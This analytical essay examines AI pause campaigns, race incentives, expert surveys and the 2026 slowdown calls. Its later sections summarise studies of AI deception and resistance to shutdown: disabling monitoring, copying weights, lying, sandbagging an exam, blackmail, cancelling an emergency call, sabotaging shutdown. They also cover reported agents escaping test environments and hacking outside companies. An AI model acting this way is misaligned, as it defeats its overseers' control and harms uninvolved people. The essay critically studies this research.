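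Halving the enmity between teams also cuts the risk sharply, from 60 to 20 per cent for five uninformed teams. Extra rivals usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to about 1.3 per cent.

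An inspector could confirm that a company is taking precautions without telling its rivals how capable its models are, so campaigners' calls for inspections may be compatible with the result about information, despite the apparent conflict. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

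### What the race can and can't explain

Any team in this model can make its AI perfectly safe by choosing s = 1. The model therefore assumes that people know how to build safe AI and leaves open only whether they will make the effort. In the full case, premises 4 to 6 are the reasons to think that they don't know how.

Competition does not show that alignment is hard. Premise 7 matters most if a method for alignment exists but finding it takes longer than the race allows. If alignment were quick and easy, even a reckless company would probably do it. If no method could exist, as Stop AI believes, less competition would only postpone the disaster.

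Extra time also helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that slowing down in 2023, when PauseAI began asking for a pause, would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's Nate Soares is less hopeful about using the time for security measures or stronger oversight, which he doubts would restrain machines that had begun to improve themselves.

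### Incentives and ideology

PauseAI mostly blames incentives. On its main page, it grants that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic want to develop AI safely, but says they are "locked in a race to the bottom" and that "various incentives" force them to keep speeding up. It also explains that the order of events matters because OpenAI planned to have future AI systems solve alignment, and a catastrophically dangerous system might come first. PauseAI doesn't name the incentives there, but premise 7 still counts as kept. In the FAQ, PauseAI calls the race "simply the result of market dynamics" and admits that it can't know for certain what motivates the companies.

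ControlAI argues that whoever wins the race "simply hands control to the AI itself". If so, winning is worth nothing, the 70 in the payoff table that gives each developer a reason to race should be a 0, and anyone who understood this wouldn't race. But this holds only if control fails, and a company that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of keeping control will still think winning is worth something.

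PauseAI's main page warns that if somebody did solve alignment, the operator of a superintelligence would have "unimaginable power". This is a good reason to want democratic control, but a general who read it might conclude that his own country should build one first, whereas ControlAI's line gives him a reason to stop.

Other activist texts also blame the beliefs of the people in the race. On the front page of *The Compendium*, Leahy and colleagues write that "Ideologically motivated companies are racing" to build AI smarter than people, with support from Big Tech and, increasingly, from states. In *The Race to AGI*, ControlAI describes the companies as largely "utopists" who expect AGI to create their ideal world and cut corners because they fear the "wrong" people will build it first. ControlAI accuses them of stoking geopolitical tension and capturing regulation, and says a tiny minority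 is endangering everyone "for their delusions".

Critics outside the pause movement have made similar arguments. In *TESCREAL*, Torres summarises a 2024 paper, co-written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that traces the race to a group of movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

What campaigners should do depends on whether incentives or ideology drive the race. If incentives drive it, replacing every chief executive would change little, because the successors would face the same incentives. Worried leaders would keep racing but would welcome a rule that also bound their rivals. Campaigners should then work for treaties, inspections and penalties, and could treat some company leaders as allies. If ideology drives the race, its leaders would carry on even if their rivals stopped, and would try to weaken any rule that got in their way. Campaigners would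 then do better to keep them from helping politicians write the rules.

The two accounts overlap, since people's beliefs affect what they think they stand to gain. A company that dreads the "wrong" winner has high enmity in Armstrong's sense, and will take more risks than a less worried company in the same market. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues at ControlAI and Conjecture, describes a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Someone with no utopian hopes could believe this and feel obliged to race.

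### The slowdown calls of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic would not pause alone because that might let the "least cautious" developers catch up. ControlAI published a post titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. ControlAI researcher Alex Amadori said the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment.

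On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of several leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

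The letter's account of the race is close to PauseAI's, but it comes from people inside the race. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected comments from the signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. One of them, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, doesn't sound like a deluded utopist, since he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder.

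But most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. All three companies compete in the same market, so incentives alone don't explain the difference. Anthropic may hire more people who worry about AI, or the organisers may have known more people there.

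On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should slow. A few months earlier, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk "would never slow down".

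Musk's agreement is compatible with Giansiracusa's argument. Both developers in the payoff table would rather both be cautious than both rush, so each could sincerely endorse a joint slowdown and keep rushing until one was in place. The incentive account predicts public support for coordination, but such support is easy to give and is almost no evidence of what a company will do next.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta faces much the same competition as other AI companies, which suggests that its leader's beliefs matter. President Trump, whose government would have to support any international effort, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But by November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline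 with China for reporting AI incidents.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would suit the leader, and Amodei promised that pacing wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage. The leader's interest in a slowdown explains Altman's support less well, since Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

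The companies' actions are better evidence than their endorsements. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July hack. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had paused some of its training too, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay there in November. PauseAI therefore goes too far when it says that incentives "force" companies to keep speeding up. A frightening incident can make a company stop for a while without an agreement, perhaps because it raises the company's own estimate of the risk. But pausing some training to investigate is still much easier than giving up the race.

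Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still rejected a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that it can be made safe. Only the first reason depends on rivals, so he would still have two reasons to continue if every other developer stopped, much as ControlAI's account of the companies would suggest. But he was also asking for laws that would bind his own company. ControlAI might call that an attempt to capture regulation, and the test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would make it lose its lead.

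Amodei also thinks competition can make companies more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both.

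The incentive account fits the events of 2026 better than *The Race to AGI* does, because many of the people ControlAI called deluded asked for help slowing down. Ideology helps explain why they wanted a slower race rather than a halt. The clearest test would be whether a company kept going after its rivals had verifiably stopped, but no company has yet been in that position.

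## Expert warnings and laboratory tests used in place of theory

ControlAI blames the heads of the AI companies in *The Race to AGI*, but cites their warnings as evidence in its April 2026 explainer. It lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction. ControlAI also writes that AIs in tests "already lie, blackmail, and even attempt to kill" to avoid shutdown. It uses the signatures and the tests in place of the full case's explanation of why a superintelligence might want something dangerous.

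### The 2023 statement

The statement is a single 22-word sentence that calls for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. García Martínez advises campaigners to open with it rather than assert the risk on their own authority. She shows parliamentarians the list of signatories, explains who the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the company heads. Sometimes a parliamentarian remarks that even Bill Gates is there. If the names alarm them, she says that she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern. She then explains how companies develop AI.

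The signatures have some value even without an explanation. Most people can't check the reasoning behind medicines and bridges, so they rely on experts. AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* makes a modest version of this point. The signatures show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, although people have often assumed that none do. If none did, the public would have a good reason to relax.

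Signed expert warnings don't show how likely extinction is. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could sign, because 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and so could someone who put it at 90 per cent. Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 per cent from Hinton. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20 per cent from Bengio and 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei. The estimates also describe different events. Bengio was talking about AI turning out "catastrophic", and Amodei about something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which many people might survive.

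Campaigners sometimes misattribute estimates. Alon Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a four-page document that urges the US Congress to act, correctly attributes the 10 to 25 per cent estimate to Amodei on the first page, but on the last page attributes it to "The CEOs building these systems".

Hundreds of signatures are also weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgments. Agreement among ten doctors means much less if nine of them have only read the first doctor's report than if each examined the patient separately. Many signatories know one another and have read the same books, so a careful listener would still want to know whether the argument in those books is sound.

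A politician who skips premise 3, assuming that AI experts have checked it, may be relying on people who have never come across it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 per cent of the experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the others may have known the idea under another name.

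The statement doesn't propose a policy either. People could sign it whether they wanted more money for safety research or a permanent ban. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and kept building AI. ControlAI can fairly cite the signatories as evidence that the danger deserves attention, but not as supporters of a ban.

Experts' worries vary as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. These results don't contradict the statement, since a person can worry about cyberattacks this year and extinction later, but they make "experts warn" a poor guide to what experts would do first.

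### Are the warnings hype?

Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly.

According to a timeline in PauseAI's FAQ, scientists and activists had been warning about the risk since the early 2000s, while Altman wrote about it on his blog in 2015 and then hardly mentioned it for years. When asked about that post at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. OpenAI published its first post on the risk six days later, after Hinton's departure and the announcement of PauseAI's first protest. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. PauseAI also asks whether OpenAI would have promised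 a fifth of its computing power to safety if it didn't believe in the danger. That argument is weaker now, because OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

More recent warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing and contain more of an argument. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety, and a senior colleague then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He also sees a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s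 human extinction warning*, 2026).

Christiano's sentence is about as short as the 2023 statement, but it says what would cause the disaster. A lawmaker who hears it can ask whether alignment has become more robust. The July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also gives a mechanism: automated research could speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Campaigners who want to keep the authority of famous names could use either one and restore part of the full case.

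### PauseAI's 14 per cent

Axios remarked that AI researchers' talk of probabilities sounds "utterly foreign" to most people. PauseAI tried to put it in familiar terms. At the top of its main page, PauseAI writes that AI researchers on average see a 14 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI, once built, will lead to "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". It then asks whether the reader would board a test flight if airplane engineers thought it had a 14 per cent chance of crashing.

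The figure matches AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

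| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 5% |

PauseAI changed "extremely bad" to "very bad" inside quotation marks. It also described a different kind of AI. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while PauseAI writes of an AI "vastly more intelligent than humans". The respondents distinguished between the two. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty.

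### Why the mean is higher than the median

PauseAI's FAQ gives both the mean of 14 per cent and the median of 5 per cent. The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle, and a few very worried people hardly affect it, but they can raise the mean a great deal. A quarter of the respondents answered 0 per cent, and 48 per cent answered at least 10. An imaginary group of 100 researchers with the same pattern might include 25 who say 0, 27 who say 5, 28 who say 10, ten who say 40 and ten who say 60. Their median is 5, and their mean is

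(25 × 0 + 27 × 5 + 28 × 10 + 10 × 40 + 10 × 60) ÷ 100 ≈ 14.

The 20 most worried people account for about 70 per cent of that total. The phrase "AI researchers on average believe" therefore describes the mean accurately, but most of these researchers gave a lower figure, and one chosen at random would probably say 5 per cent or less.

The mean of 14 per cent would still be a sensible estimate of the risk if the passenger trusted all the engineers equally and had no idea which one was right. Using the lower figure wouldn't change the decision, because nobody would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing either.

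### Newer answers

AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023, contacting researchers who had published in six venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, 15 per cent of those contacted. The mean answer to the question PauseAI relies on had fallen to 9 per cent, but the median was still 5 per cent. PauseAI's main page still gave the 2022 mean in February 2026.

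Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents estimated | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

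PauseAI could therefore defend a figure of about 14 per cent by citing a different question. But the second row is a reason to be careful with all of these numbers. Its mean is higher than the first row's, even though the first row covers every way AI could cause extinction and the second covers only loss of control. AI Impacts saw the same oddity in 2022 and suggested that it might be noise. That is less plausible with the larger 2023 samples, where the two means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made researchers more pessimistic, even though it gave them no new information.

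Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 survey and of the effective altruism movement's growing focus on speculative AI threats. In response to the concern that worried people were more likely to reply, AI Impacts says in its methodology FAQ that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the last page. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent.

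This supports the median better than the mean. People who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers, so a modest surplus of them could raise the mean without changing the median. Results can depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent for an audience at Harvard that answered a version of the first question in the table before the event began.

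### Passengers and engineers

PauseAI's comparison of AI researchers to airplane engineers makes the researchers' guesses about extinction seem more reliable than they are. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and study the records of thousands of flights, while AI researchers have no theory that yields a probability of extinction and no previous extinctions to count. The comparison obscures this lack of engineering knowledge, which is one of the best reasons to worry about AI.

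The plane analogy also leaves out the reasons for flying. A test passenger gains little by boarding, but the researchers who gave the worst outcome from AI a 14 per cent chance gave the best outcome 24 per cent. Someone who needed an operation in another city might accept a risk that a tourist would refuse. PauseAI could answer that the patient can wait for a safer plane, much as a pause would let people wait for safer AI.

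PauseAI adds in its FAQ that "right now, we're all boarding the AI plane". This is the most persuasive part of the comparison because it is about consent. A company that builds a superintelligence exposes people to a risk they never agreed to and can't escape. That objection would be almost as strong if the figure were 5 or 9 per cent, so PauseAI could correct its figure without weakening the argument much.

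The comparison also suggests that the engineers want to ground the plane, but in 2023 most AI researchers did not favour a slowdown. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent chose a slower speed, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Opinion may since have moved towards PauseAI's position. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is unknown, but answers to a direct question about slowing down are better evidence for a pause than any estimate of doom.

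Expecting serious harm is also different from expecting extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause a major harm by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 70 per cent. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

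The 2023 respondents gave the activists' premises mixed support. More than half thought the alignment problem, as summarized by Stuart Russell, was very important or among the most important problems in the field. But Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and the median respondent rated only one, "take actions to attain power", as less likely than not. Laboratory tests appeal to campaigners partly because evidence that an AI has already tried to stop people shutting it down seems to make such opinions unnecessary.

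### Three laboratory studies

García Martínez recommends a December 2024 paper from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, and a video that explains it in under two minutes. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave six models simulated office tasks. In most tests, they told the model to pursue a goal, often at all costs. The model then came across documents showing that its developers wanted something different or planned to replace it. The researchers looked for "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge.

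Five of the six models did this in at least one test. The most dramatic behaviour was rare. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5 per cent of the relevant runs, and tried to copy what it took to be its own weights in about 2 per cent. When Apollo questioned o1 afterwards, the model kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers.

In a less dramatic but more revealing test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an arithmetic exam after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove its mathematical ability. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 99 per cent when a high score was in its interest. It also underperformed on purpose when the researchers had given it no goal, so whatever it was protecting in that case must have come from its training rather than the prompt.

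The word "capable" in the paper's title is precise. Meinke and colleagues tested whether models could scheme, and how often the models did so depends on the situations the researchers designed for that purpose.

The blackmail result comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at an imaginary firm. The firm's messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail.

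ControlAI's phrase "attempt to kill" refers to a harsher version of the scenario, in which the executive was trapped in an overheating server room and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived. ControlAI's sentence is accurate because it includes the words "in testing scenarios", but readers may not realise that the victim was a character in a text.

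In the third study, from 2025, the California non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. In the first results, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven when the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown. The highest rate across later models and prompts was 97 per cent.

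Torres's briefing for Congress reports that the model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 tests "even when explicitly told to allow shutdown". He seems to have used the number from the tests without that instruction. With the instruction, the model sabotaged its shutdown in seven of 100 tests. That would still have been alarming, since a machine should obey a plain instruction to let people turn it off. But the drop from 79 to seven suggests that the instruction mattered a great deal, and lawmakers can't learn that from the briefing.

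### Contrived scenarios and unclear instructions

In July 2025, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers on AI scheming were repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Psychologists at that time believed they had taught apes to use sign language, but closer study of the recordings showed that the most famous ape, a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, was largely copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues say that researchers on scheming rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, don't define clearly what they are looking for, and use words such as "pretend" that assume a human-like mind.

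The critics do not claim that AI can't scheme, and they think the possibility deserves better experiments. Some of their criticism applies less to the studies that campaigners cite most. As controls, Anthropic did runs without a threat, and Apollo gave an exam with no penalty for a high score. In both studies the model behaved very differently under the control condition, so its behaviour in the main test was not random error.

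The objection that the scenarios invite the behaviour is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they had blocked the harmless ways out and placed the important facts conspicuously close together. The models had also been trained on many thrillers, so they could recognise an affair and a deadline as a setup for blackmail. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it thought it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious exercise. It also suggests that models which recognise tests may look safer in them than they are.

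The behaviour could do harm even if the model were only role-playing, because a model that plays a villain while controlling a real company's email sends real threats. But the cause helps predict whether training will stop the behaviour. If a model blackmails because the prompt resembles a thriller, developers may be able to train the habit away, but if it does so because it has a lasting goal of its own, the same training may only teach it to be more careful.

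Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's shutdown test. They concluded that the model interfered with the shutdown because it treated finishing the problems as its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Palisade replied that ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. In its own tests, some models still interfered under clearer instructions, and they did so more often when told that they would never run again.

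Nanda later put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He evidently doesn't think that finding a mundane explanation for one experiment removes the danger, and his concern doesn't depend on that experiment.

ControlAI adds that this behaviour "isn't a bug an engineer can fix" and that nobody at the companies knows how to stop it. But in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported reducing it by training models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert action. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement.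 ControlAI would be correct to say that nobody knows how to stop the behaviour reliably or how to be sure it has stopped.

### Beyond the contrived tests

Torres's April briefing collects evidence from 2026 that answers part of the complaint about artificial scenarios. Anthropic reported that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model escaped a secured test environment and then, unprompted, posted details of what it had done on public websites. In 29 per cent of safety audits, the model recognised that it was in a test but didn't say so. Academics at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models schemed to protect other models from shutdown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 real-world incidents of deceptive or covert behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts, and a fivefold increase in six months.

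Torres says AI systems did these things "without being instructed or trained to act this way". In the Mythos case, he says nobody asked for the posting but doesn't say whether anyone asked for the escape, which Summerfield would want to know first. The 698 incidents can be used to estimate a rate of misbehaviour only if the transcripts are a fair sample of ordinary use. The increase could partly reflect more people letting agents work unsupervised.

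The intrusions of summer 2026 leave less room for doubt, because they had real victims. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the test. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes tens of thousands of messages in which the agents discussed what they were doing.

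These incidents support a more limited claim than ControlAI's. An agent that breaks into a website to complete a task is pursuing a goal people gave it, using a method they would have forbidden. It can do this without fearing shutdown or having goals of its own. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems unable to cause a real loss of control, and ControlAI's explainer concedes much the same.

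### How far the tests support premises 3 and 4

Premise 3 is that most goals favour survival and resources. The critics' explanation of the shutdown study helps the activists' case for this premise more than either side tends to notice. DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini interfered in order to finish its mathematics, not for the sake of its own survival, which is how a survival subgoal would arise according to the theory. Apollo's exam and the break-in at Hugging Face fit the same pattern. The useful resource was an ability in the first case and access to other computers in the second.

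So the tests give fair support to one step of premise 3. Models that have a goal can work out that shutdown or modification would obstruct it, and some act on that conclusion. The tests give little support to the word "most", because the researchers tried only a few goals and usually set them up to conflict with what people wanted. The tests also provide almost no evidence about how far an AI would go to protect its goal. Delaying a shutdown to answer two more questions does not show that a model would try to control the world, which is the gap that Thorstad identified.

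PauseAI uses this evidence more carefully than ControlAI does. Its main page gives the reason for each subgoal and then links to a case in which an AI seems to have pursued it, while ControlAI's explainer gives only the cases. PauseAI's reason would still hold if the case turned out to have another explanation.

Premise 4 is that training does not reliably instil the intended goal. The blackmail results are good evidence that training is unreliable. All the companies involved had trained their models to avoid harming people, and in an unusual situation that training failed, in some models almost every time. The intrusions show that such failures also happen where they can hurt someone. But most of the experiments don't show that training produced a secret goal, because the researchers supplied the goal in the prompt. Claude also failed an exam deliberately when it had been given no goal,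 which is the best evidence among the three studies that a model can protect something it acquired in training. However, it was probably protecting something close to what Anthropic had intended, such as being useful.

If o3 stops interfering when told that shutdown has priority, training has given it a considerable tendency to follow instructions. A campaigner who cites the 79 runs as evidence for premise 4 should also accept DeepMind's result with clear instructions as evidence against it.

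Neither set of results can be extended to a superintelligence without the theory that the explainer leaves out. If the next generation of models never lied, blackmailed or resisted shutdown in any test, a reader who knew the risk from ControlAI's list but had never heard of deceptive alignment would reasonably conclude that engineers had fixed the bug.

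## What the short version achieved and what it cost

A campaign can succeed without teaching the theory, and ControlAI's work in the UK Parliament is the best-documented attempt to do so. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it began asking for signatures in September 2024. The first staffers and MPs to see its statement said the word "extinction" would put everybody off. By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staffers alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

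The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters took the biggest risk. The next 30 or 40 came steadily as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and each new signature took less work.

Some parliamentarians then went further than the statement. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat in two debates, one about an international moratorium, and repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans. These speeches are better evidence of understanding than the signatures, since a peer who argues for a moratorium has to give some reason for it.

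On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 others co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, writing on LessWrong as Andrea (2026), quotes the amendment's description of superintelligent AI as systems that can, among other things, "escape human oversight". This is the danger described in the full case, but the campaign statement never mentions it. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

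However, an emergency shutdown is an odd remedy for that danger because, according to premise 6, people may not be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists. The power to shut systems down could be valuable against weaker ones, which even PauseAI thinks people could switch off, but it would not prevent a company from building a stronger one.

### How much the campaign caused

In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time advisers had done most of the work. They rank the campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and recommend giving ControlAI more money.

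The two writers acknowledge that they are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. Their figures also allow a less flattering comparison with Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union. About 46 of ControlAI's Westminster signatories are MPs, since the signatories are split almost equally between the two houses.

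| Campaign | Period | Signatories per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | about 12 months | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as either campaign, but it had a sympathetic press and a wealthy chairman, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI did impressively to match Zero Hour's pace. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, but when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

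The assessment rates ControlAI's request as demanding. The difficulty was in signing a statement that contained the word "extinction". Signatories were asking the government to keep a promise it had already made, though, which made the request easier in one respect, because a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's policy.

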